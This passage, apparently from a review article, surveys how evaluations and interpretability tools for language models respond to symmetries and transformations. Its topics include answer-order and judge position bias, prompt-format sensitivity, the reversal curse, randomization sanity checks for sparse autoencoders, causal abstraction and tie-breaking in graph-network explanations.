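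They also tested whether the bias comes from the option letters or from position in the list. Assigning the letters in random order, so that B might label the first option, hardly changed GPT-3.5's bias, but removing the letters reduced it sharply. They concluded that most of the bias comes from the letters. But on legal questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) later found that position mattered more than the letter. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that their choices clustered near the start of the list, even when the numbering ran backward.

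Recent reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, are much more stable. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, with the answer options both in their original order and shuffled. The third column below shows how many answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which each model answered every question five times.

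| Model | Accuracy, original and shuffled | Right/wrong changes | Same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8%, 98.7% | 0.5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9%, 98.0% | 1.1% | 92% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2%, 93.2% | 6.2% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7%, 57.5% | 29.7% | 35% |

For the small model, Ku notes that about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and takes this as a sign of random responding. The balance alone doesn't rule out a position bias, because a model that always guessed A would show it too if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters. Better evidence for random responding is that none of the models chose some letters significantly more often than others, and that the small model rarely gave the same answer five times. The result for the large models is less general than it looks, because a model that gets 98 percent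 right is seldom unsure.

Order still matters on other tasks. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested how models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, pick the best of several candidate answers to questions about videos. It concludes that position bias "narrows at the frontier but does not disappear".

### Judges that prefer the first or second answer

Many evaluations use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. A fair judge is equivariant, which means that if the two answers swap positions, its verdict should switch between "first" and "second", and a tie should remain a tie.

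*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared answers to 80 questions from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5 percent of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5 percent when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3 percent when first and 23.8 percent when second. Both judges' prompts included an instruction not to let the order influence them. Swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 46 percent of these questions, but on only 5 percent when Vicuna was compared with a much weaker model, so order matters most when the answers are close in quality.

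Tests that use identical answers can miss position bias. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the judges always called identical answers a tie, but all of them showed a strong position bias when the answers differed. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports that the bias has become negligible, based on pairs of identical answers shown to five newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shares of first and second choices differed by at most 4 percentage points.

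Studies that swap the order of two different answers still find large effects. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising. After a swap, their verdicts failed to change as they should in 31 percent of cases on average, and in 24 percent for the best judge. Some of these failures may be random, but chance is a weaker explanation for a consistent preference for one position, which *BayesJudge* (2026) found when models compared summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of them and the first in both orders for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for whichever summary came second.

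Position bias also affects judges that grade one text at a time, because they still choose a score from a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed the order in which the instructions listed the scores and found a position bias across six judges. Reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, also have a position bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured deviations of 2 to 28 percent depending on the correct answer's position.

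### Prompt formats and rigid scoring

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. They varied the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation and spacing around those labels, and the style of the option letters, as in (A) or [A]. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

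Formats also affected comparisons between models. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format.

Part of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Many tests check only which option the model gives the highest probability, or search the output for an exact string. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared such scoring with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, using seven models and twelve prompt templates. On a set of science questions, switching to the judge reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates from 0.28 to 0.005. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Rigid scoring therefore has too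 little invariance, because the score can change with phrasing even when the answer doesn't.

Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust than researchers had believed. But when they had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, only 73 percent of the questions had answers that were all correct or all incorrect across the twelve templates. For a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52 percent. A model's total score can therefore stay almost the same while many of its answers change.

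Other studies still find large format effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by 30 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that four models differed sharply in their sensitivity to format. By contrast, GPT-5's accuracy on the law school questions stayed between 98.6 and 98.8 percent across the three very different prompts Ku tried.

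### Averaging over orders and reporting the spread

Averaging over all rotations of the options cancels any fixed preference for a letter or position, but it needs one run per rotation. Zheng and colleagues developed a correction that needs fewer runs. They rotate the options for a small share of the questions and estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of content. They then divide the model's probabilities on the remaining questions by these estimates. Suppose the estimates for A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and on one question the model gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing gives 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the corrected answer is B instead of A.

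The average score doesn't measure how consistent a model is. The model that picks A when unsure averages 70, and so does a model that knows 70 answers and gives the same wrong answers to the other 30 questions in every order. The range of scores distinguishes them here, because the first model's scores vary from 66 to 76. But if the original answer key had spread the correct answers evenly across the positions, the first model would have scored exactly 70 in every rotation while changing its answer to 40 questions. The share of questions on which the answer changes is therefore a better measure of inconsistency.

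*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social stereotypes, where it could choose "unknown" instead of a person or group. With the answer options in a single fixed order, the rate of "unknown" answers differed by only 0.21 percentage points from the average over three rotations. But on 7.8 percent of the questions, the order determined whether the model chose "unknown" or a person or group.

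Averaging also hides sensitivity to order in pairwise judging. ChatGPT's verdicts in the two orders give Vicuna an average win rate of 42.5 percent, which looks close, but swapping the answers changed the result for 66 of the 80 questions. Some evaluators instead record a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree, as Soumik did in one strategy. This also removes the bias from the result, but a tie can then mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judge was inconsistent.

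The gain in accuracy from averaging can also be small. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair six times. It agreed with the majority of human judges 60.9 percent of the time when all six runs used the same order and 62.5 percent when three runs used each order. With 80 questions, the difference is about one question.

Shuffling also can't correct a test whose wrong options are easy to recognize. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* gave models the answer options for legal questions without the questions themselves, and placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that chose only by position would average exactly 25 percent, so a higher score must come from the content of the options, which shuffling doesn't change.

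### Opinions that came from the answer format

Order effects have also led to wrong claims about whose opinions models share. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and recorded the probability of each option. All the models showed a substantial bias involving the letter A. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change GPT-2's apparent majority from men to women.

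When answers were averaged over the order of the options, base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, gave every option about the same probability whatever the question. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later showed that these groups had the most evenly spread answers of any in the survey. Any model that answers close to uniformly will therefore appear to agree with them, regardless of its training data.

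The uniform averages don't show that the models hold balanced opinions either. Averaged over the orders, a model that always picks A gives each option the same probability, and so does a model that is undecided in every order. Telling them apart requires looking at the results for each order.

Presentation order also strongly affected the social judgments of two later models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026). The size of the effect depended on the profession in question. An earlier experiment with human participants had found no significant effect of order. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) warns that such instability makes it hard to treat political and value scores as stable traits of a model.

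### From "A is B" to "B is A"

Testers also assume symmetry when they ask about a fact in only one direction. Someone who has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, and these testers assume that the same is true of a language model.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model named the right person from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but gave the right description from the name 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description from the name 50 percent of the time and the right name from the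 description 0 percent of the time, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues also found a gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when asked about the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence because they don't know how often each order appeared in the training data. The comparison also favors the first direction, since they tested the reverse only on pairs that GPT-4 had already produced.

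GPT-4 had no difficulty inferring "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, so the failure does not mean that models can't understand the relation. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on "A is B" teaches it to produce B after A, but not A after B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments in which training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that the failure also occurs because models represent the same concept inconsistently and mix it up with others.

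The result also depends on the form of the question, much as the apparent code of OthelloGPT depended on the labels used for its probes. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the fine-tuning with other models and added multiple-choice questions with four options. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B could identify the person from the description:

| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
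|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

A tester who used only open questions would conclude that the model hadn't learned the facts in the first row, and one who used only multiple choice would conclude the same about the second row, where the score is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to start from names when it recalls facts. Names among the options help it recall facts that it learned with the name first, but not facts that it learned with the name later.

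Larger recent models still have the problem, though they can partly overcome it with a chain of thought. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known if the model could answer questions about it in both directions, with two wordings for each. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without a chain of thought. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not in multiple choice. With a chain of thought, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without one, and the improvement was particularly large on reverse questions.

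Changes to training can also reduce the failure. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forward and backward, while keeping names intact. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models can sometimes reverse facts even after ordinary fine-tuning, when the facts belong to a larger structure of knowledge. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) enabled reversal, even in a one-layer transformer, by adding a special kind of example to the training data.

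A fair test must also use the correct inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always produce a valid statement. "A dog is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a dog, so a model that does not make this reversal is correct.

A model that answers questions about a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models trained to predict missing words from the text on both sides. These models could answer reverse questions, but probes and distances between their activations suggested that they had stored the two directions as separate entries.

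## How can a mismatch be detected, and which symmetries should a tool have?

Asking about a fact in both directions, shuffling answer options and rescaling a head's weights are all versions of one test, in which the researcher makes a change, then checks whether it affects the model and whether it affects the measurement. The test can detect too much or too little invariance in almost any tool. It can't establish which differences a tool should ignore, and researchers disagree about that.

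### A test with four outcomes

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a transformation, such as rotating the activations at one layer, reordering the hidden neurons or replacing the weights with random numbers.
2. Apply it and measure how much the model's behavior changes.
3. Run the tool before and after, and measure how much its output changes.
4. Compare the two results.

| | Tool's output changes | Tool's output stays the same |
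|---|---|---|
| Model's behavior changes | Possible match | Too much invariance |
| Model's behavior stays the same | Too little invariance | Match for this transformation |

The top-left result is only a possible match because the tool's output may change in the wrong way, for example by ranking a component higher when it has become less important. A match in the bottom row is also weak evidence on its own, since a tool that always gives the same answer would pass. A fair test therefore needs at least one transformation that changes the model's behavior and one that doesn't.

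Both measurements need a baseline, such as the overlap between repeated searches that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to judge differences between circuits. If the tool should be equivariant, the researcher must undo the expected change before comparing. For example, when neurons are reordered, their individual scores should move with them. Comparing individual answers is also safer than comparing total accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change.

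*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes two such tests for the language model Claude, which is used as a tool to identify a network's task from its weights. In one test, the researchers reorder the hidden neurons, confirm on 4,096 random inputs that the outputs differ by less than 0.00001, and check whether Claude's answer changes. In the other, they give Claude an untrained network. The prompt always allows the answer "untrained", so if Claude confidently names a task, it is relying on prior expectations rather than on the weights. The reordering test was close to trivial for Claude, so the untrained networks are probably the more informative control.

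### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Replacing a network's weights with random ones removes everything it has learned, so a tool meant to find learned structure should then give a very different result. Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps in 2018 and found that some methods produced similar maps before and after randomization. Such a map might outline a dog because the outline is prominent in the image, whether or not the network uses it to recognize dogs.

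Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but kept the trained embeddings in one of them. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word never had the same embedding twice.

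They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it most. The researchers marked tokens in further examples, and the language model used the description to judge whether they had marked the right ones. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

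A random network can score well because it still gives each word a consistent vector. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one latent in layer 12 responded to the word "trainers". Heap and colleagues also show how structure in the input can survive random weights. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the sparse code z, so an SAE may be able to find z in either case. Experiments with small networks suggest that random layers may also make activations sparser, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

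The SAE latents did differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from early to late layers in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. Some trained-model latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, as we would expect if they represented abstract concepts.

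The average description score did not reflect this difference. It also stayed about the same for Pythia-1B when the SAE had very few latents and reconstructed the activations much worse. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn. An SAE may even describe a random network correctly, since the network does pass on the identity of words. But it is a mistake to treat a high average score as evidence of learned computation.

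*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead salmon.) The researcher applies the tool to many randomized networks and counts how many score at least as high as the real one. If 7 out of 99 do, the p-value is (7 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.08. This is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the real network's score is not statistically significant.

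Randomizing only part of the setup is often more useful than randomizing the whole network, because a tool can distinguish a trained network from a random one and still miss the difference a researcher cares about. Reinitializing one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have fitted arbitrary labels.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

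Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized part of the SAE instead. They tried three versions, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. In the first, the latents' directions were random and fixed. In the second, the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent were random and fixed. In the third, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

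| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees. For example, (1, 0) can turn to (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the perpendicular direction (0, 1). A good score for this version therefore doesn't show that learning the directions is unnecessary.

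Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four types of SAE reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 percent. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well even when most of its latents are wrong.

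Changing only the SAE's random seed tests for the opposite fault, because the model stays the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none.

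Deleting the unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than deleting stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents because they are active less often. As a group, the unstable latents covered similar subspaces from seed to seed. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs can divide the same curve into latents in several equally valid ways.

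Stability doesn't show that the model uses a latent, however. Regularities in the text would also reappear with every seed.

### Two networks with the same activations

Tools that take only activations as input, including standard SAEs, are necessarily too invariant in one respect, because their output doesn't depend on how later layers use those activations. If two networks are identical up to the layer under study but differ after it, their activations at that layer are the same, so the tool gives the same account of both.

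Suppose a layer represents four kinds of objects: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. An SAE could learn one latent for each kind, with one active at a time, or separate latents for colors and shapes, with two active at a time. The sparsity penalty favors the first solution. That solution may suit a network whose next layer responds only to red squares, but not one whose next layer uses color and shape separately.

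The activations may also contain structure that comes only from the data. Suppose a network adds two inputs, and in all its data the second input is the square of the first, as in (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The inputs lie on a parabola, and so do any activations that copy them. The network only adds, so it would output 3 for (2, 1), a pair that never occurs in the data. But a researcher who saw the parabola in the activations could wrongly conclude that the network had learned about squares.

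Testing the network outside its usual data exposes the mistake here. In a language model, researchers can instead change the activation and observe the output, as they did with OthelloGPT's representation of the board. Gradients and later weights also provide information about how the network uses an activation. Activations are still a reasonable place to start because they contain everything that the later layers receive from that point, but only the later layers determine which parts of it matter.

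### What happens when a tool assumes too little

Some small recurrent networks store the order of a sequence in the size of their vectors, where linear tools can miss it. This seems a good reason to allow nonlinear tools, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that a common test of what a network computes becomes almost meaningless when the tool is unrestricted.

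Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. A researcher trains an alignment map, which converts each activation into new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then copies those coordinates from a run on one input into a run on another, converts the result back into an activation, and lets the network continue. The test succeeds if the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give if the variable's value were copied between the same two inputs.

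Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect alignment map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to match the algorithm's variables.
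- The network solves the task.

The map can succeed by doing the computation itself. Since every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input and output the value that the algorithm would have computed. After the swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs.

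Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The algorithm had a single yes-or-no variable for the order in which the two names appear. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size, which can't do the task. The scores came from test examples outside the training data, so memorization does not explain them.

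The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Linear maps were nearly perfect only on the fully trained model. The linear version of the tool therefore passed the weight-randomization test, and the nonlinear version failed it.

In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, even flexible maps did not match one of the proposed algorithms, which stayed at about 50 percent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small for it.

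Assuming linearity may do little harm in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model nonlinearly storing a variable it uses, counting circles as linear. However, researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, so they may have missed such cases. A reasonable compromise is to try maps of increasing complexity on both trained and random networks, and to trust a result only if the trained network does clearly better.

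### Symmetries or causal claims?

If every tool needs assumptions, researchers need some way to choose them. Barbiero and colleagues start from the person who will use the explanation. They propose that a model is interpretable to that person if it has four symmetries:

- **Inference equivariance:** The user can predict the model's output. Translating an input into the user's terms and then predicting gives the same result as running the model and then translating its output.
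- **Information invariance:** A much shorter description of the input keeps everything that matters for the output.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** The model's concepts mean the same as the user's.
- **Structural invariance:** The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

The second symmetry makes the first practical to check. Checking predictions for every black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels would take 2¹⁰⁰ comparisons, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues argue that methods that score individual pixels or words don't satisfy the second symmetry, because they work on the full input and don't guarantee a shorter description.

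*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) raises a second objection, besides the missing link between violated symmetries and actual failures. A search limited to symmetries that people find meaningful may miss structure that is important in the model but has no human equivalent.

They propose starting from the claim instead. A claim may be about a correlation, about the average effect of an intervention, or about what would have happened on one particular input if an activation had been different. Each kind needs stronger evidence than the one before. The evidence must also make the answer identifiable, meaning that it rules out all alternatives except those that make no difference to the claim. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence.

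The "trainers" latent from the untrained Pythia model shows how the two approaches differ. Its automatic description begins with nouns for people who train others, but its strongest examples include sports shoes and medical simulators.

The proposal by Barbiero and colleagues detects the wrong description, because the user's concept covers people while the latent responds to a word. If the description is changed to "the word 'trainers'", a user could predict quite well when the latent is active, but the network still hasn't learned anything. Inference equivariance reveals this only if the researcher chooses to have the user predict the network's output rather than the latent's activity.

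Joshi and colleagues make the choice explicit. The description score shows only a correlation between the description and the latent's activity. To claim that the model uses a concept of trainers, a researcher would have to change the latent and observe the output. Even that may not be enough, because the random models in Sutter and colleagues' experiments also passed an intervention test, so identifiability matters too. An SAE would be identifiable if every equally good solution had the same latents, apart from their order and scale. The results on random seeds show that ordinary SAEs don't meet this standard.

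The causal approach does better on this example because it prevents a researcher from confusing a statement about the latent with one about the model. But identifiability is itself a kind of symmetry requirement, since it specifies which transformations of an answer the evidence can't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues accept that the two approaches complement each other, and suggest that the acceptable transformations depend on what the result is for:

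| Use | Transformations that do no harm |
|---|---|
| Classifying activations into two groups | Any invertible linear map, plus an offset |
| Steering | Mixing related concepts within their own subspace |
| Editing individual facts | Reordering and rescaling the variables |

They leave open whether these limits are sufficient in practice. If the limits are sufficient, a steering tool may ignore differences that would make an edit to a single fact fail.

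*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) partly answers the first objection by turning each of three symmetries into a constraint that measures how far a model violates it. For example, enlarging an apple should raise the model's value for "size" if it raises the user's, and replacing a coach with a pair of shoes should lower the value for "person who trains others". If the latent stayed just as active, the constraint would measure a violation. The second objection still applies, because these constraints compare the model with concepts the user already has.

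### Enforcing a symmetry inside a transformer

Researchers can also change the model to make its symmetries visible. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify a point using labeled examples in the prompt. The order of the point's coordinates and the numbering of the classes shouldn't matter for this task, but ordinary training produced weights with little visible structure.

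They therefore trained a second version, randomly reordering the coordinates and classes before each attention block and restoring the original order afterward. They chose a new order every time the model ran, so it had to learn weights that work for all orders and couldn't simply adjust them to cancel a fixed one. A matrix that treats all coordinates alike has one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else, so a 5-by-5 matrix of this kind has 2 free numbers instead of 25.

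The resulting weights were simple enough for Lutz and colleagues to write down the algorithm. If each row of X holds one example's features and each row of Y its label, every layer computes

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ)

X ← X + α′AX

Y ← Y + γ′AY.

The matrix A contains attention weights, which are larger between examples with similar features or the same label. The numbers α, γ, α′ and γ′ can differ between layers. Suppose two examples from different classes lie at 1 and −1, and each has an attention weight of 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on the other. With α′ = 0.5, the first moves to 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.4 and the second to −1.4, so the classes move apart.

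Lutz and colleagues compared the constrained model with an ordinary one, averaging the predictions of five training runs of each. Across 10,000 tasks, the two models' averaged probabilities for the correct class agreed almost perfectly (R² above 0.98). The models also responded similarly to small changes in the examples and in the point to classify.

This is good evidence that the two models behave alike, but not that they use the same steps internally. Theiss and colleagues showed that networks that compute the same function can have very different hidden activations. The transformers were also much simpler than language models, with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward blocks or LayerNorm.

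### When symmetry forces a tie

Some network architectures guarantee a symmetry. For example, a graph neural network that takes a molecule as a set of atoms and bonds gives the same prediction whatever order the atoms are listed in. If the atoms are reordered, an explanation should be reordered in the same way. According to *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026), Crabbé and van der Schaar proved in 2023 that two common gradient methods, saliency and Integrated Gradients, have this property. They also tested random reorderings to estimate how far other methods violate it.

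Xu and colleagues point out that a method with the right symmetry can still lead to an arbitrary explanation. Some molecules have two identical nitro groups in matching positions. An equivariant method must give both groups the same scores, and in their experiments Integrated Gradients did. But researchers usually show only the k bonds with the highest scores. If the cutoff falls among bonds with equal scores, the software breaks the tie, often by their order in a file, so the final report has too little invariance even though the scores have the right symmetry.

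They tested 25 such molecules with a limit of ten bonds, as in two influential earlier papers. In 6 of them (24 percent), the report included exactly one of the two groups, and the mirror-image explanation worked equally well for the model in all six. Symmetries of some kind are common in this field. In Mutagenicity, a standard dataset, 93.4 percent of the 4,337 molecules have at least one.

Whether a tool can avoid the problem depends on how many bonds it must report. Bonds that a symmetry can exchange form an orbit, and a neutral report must include all of an orbit or none of it. Suppose four bonds score above the cutoff, and the bonds tied at the cutoff form one orbit of four and one of two. A report can then have six, eight or ten bonds without splitting an orbit, but a report of nine must split one. Xu and colleagues proved this criterion and checked the core of the proof in Lean, a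 proof assistant.

The network can also treat atoms as equivalent when a chemist wouldn't. Xu and colleagues' main network doesn't take bond types as input, so it can't distinguish the two oxygen atoms of a nitro group, although the usual structural formula gives one a double bond and the other a single bond. An explanation that highlights only one of these atoms shows a distinction that the network can't make.

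Repeating the analysis doesn't reveal the problem, because choosing among equivalent bonds by file order gives the same explanation every time and therefore a perfect stability score of 1. Choosing among them at random scores only 0.80, although the explanations are equally accurate. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting whole orbits, or complete sets of equivalent bonds, which removes the arbitrary choice and adds an average of 0.43 bonds per molecule.
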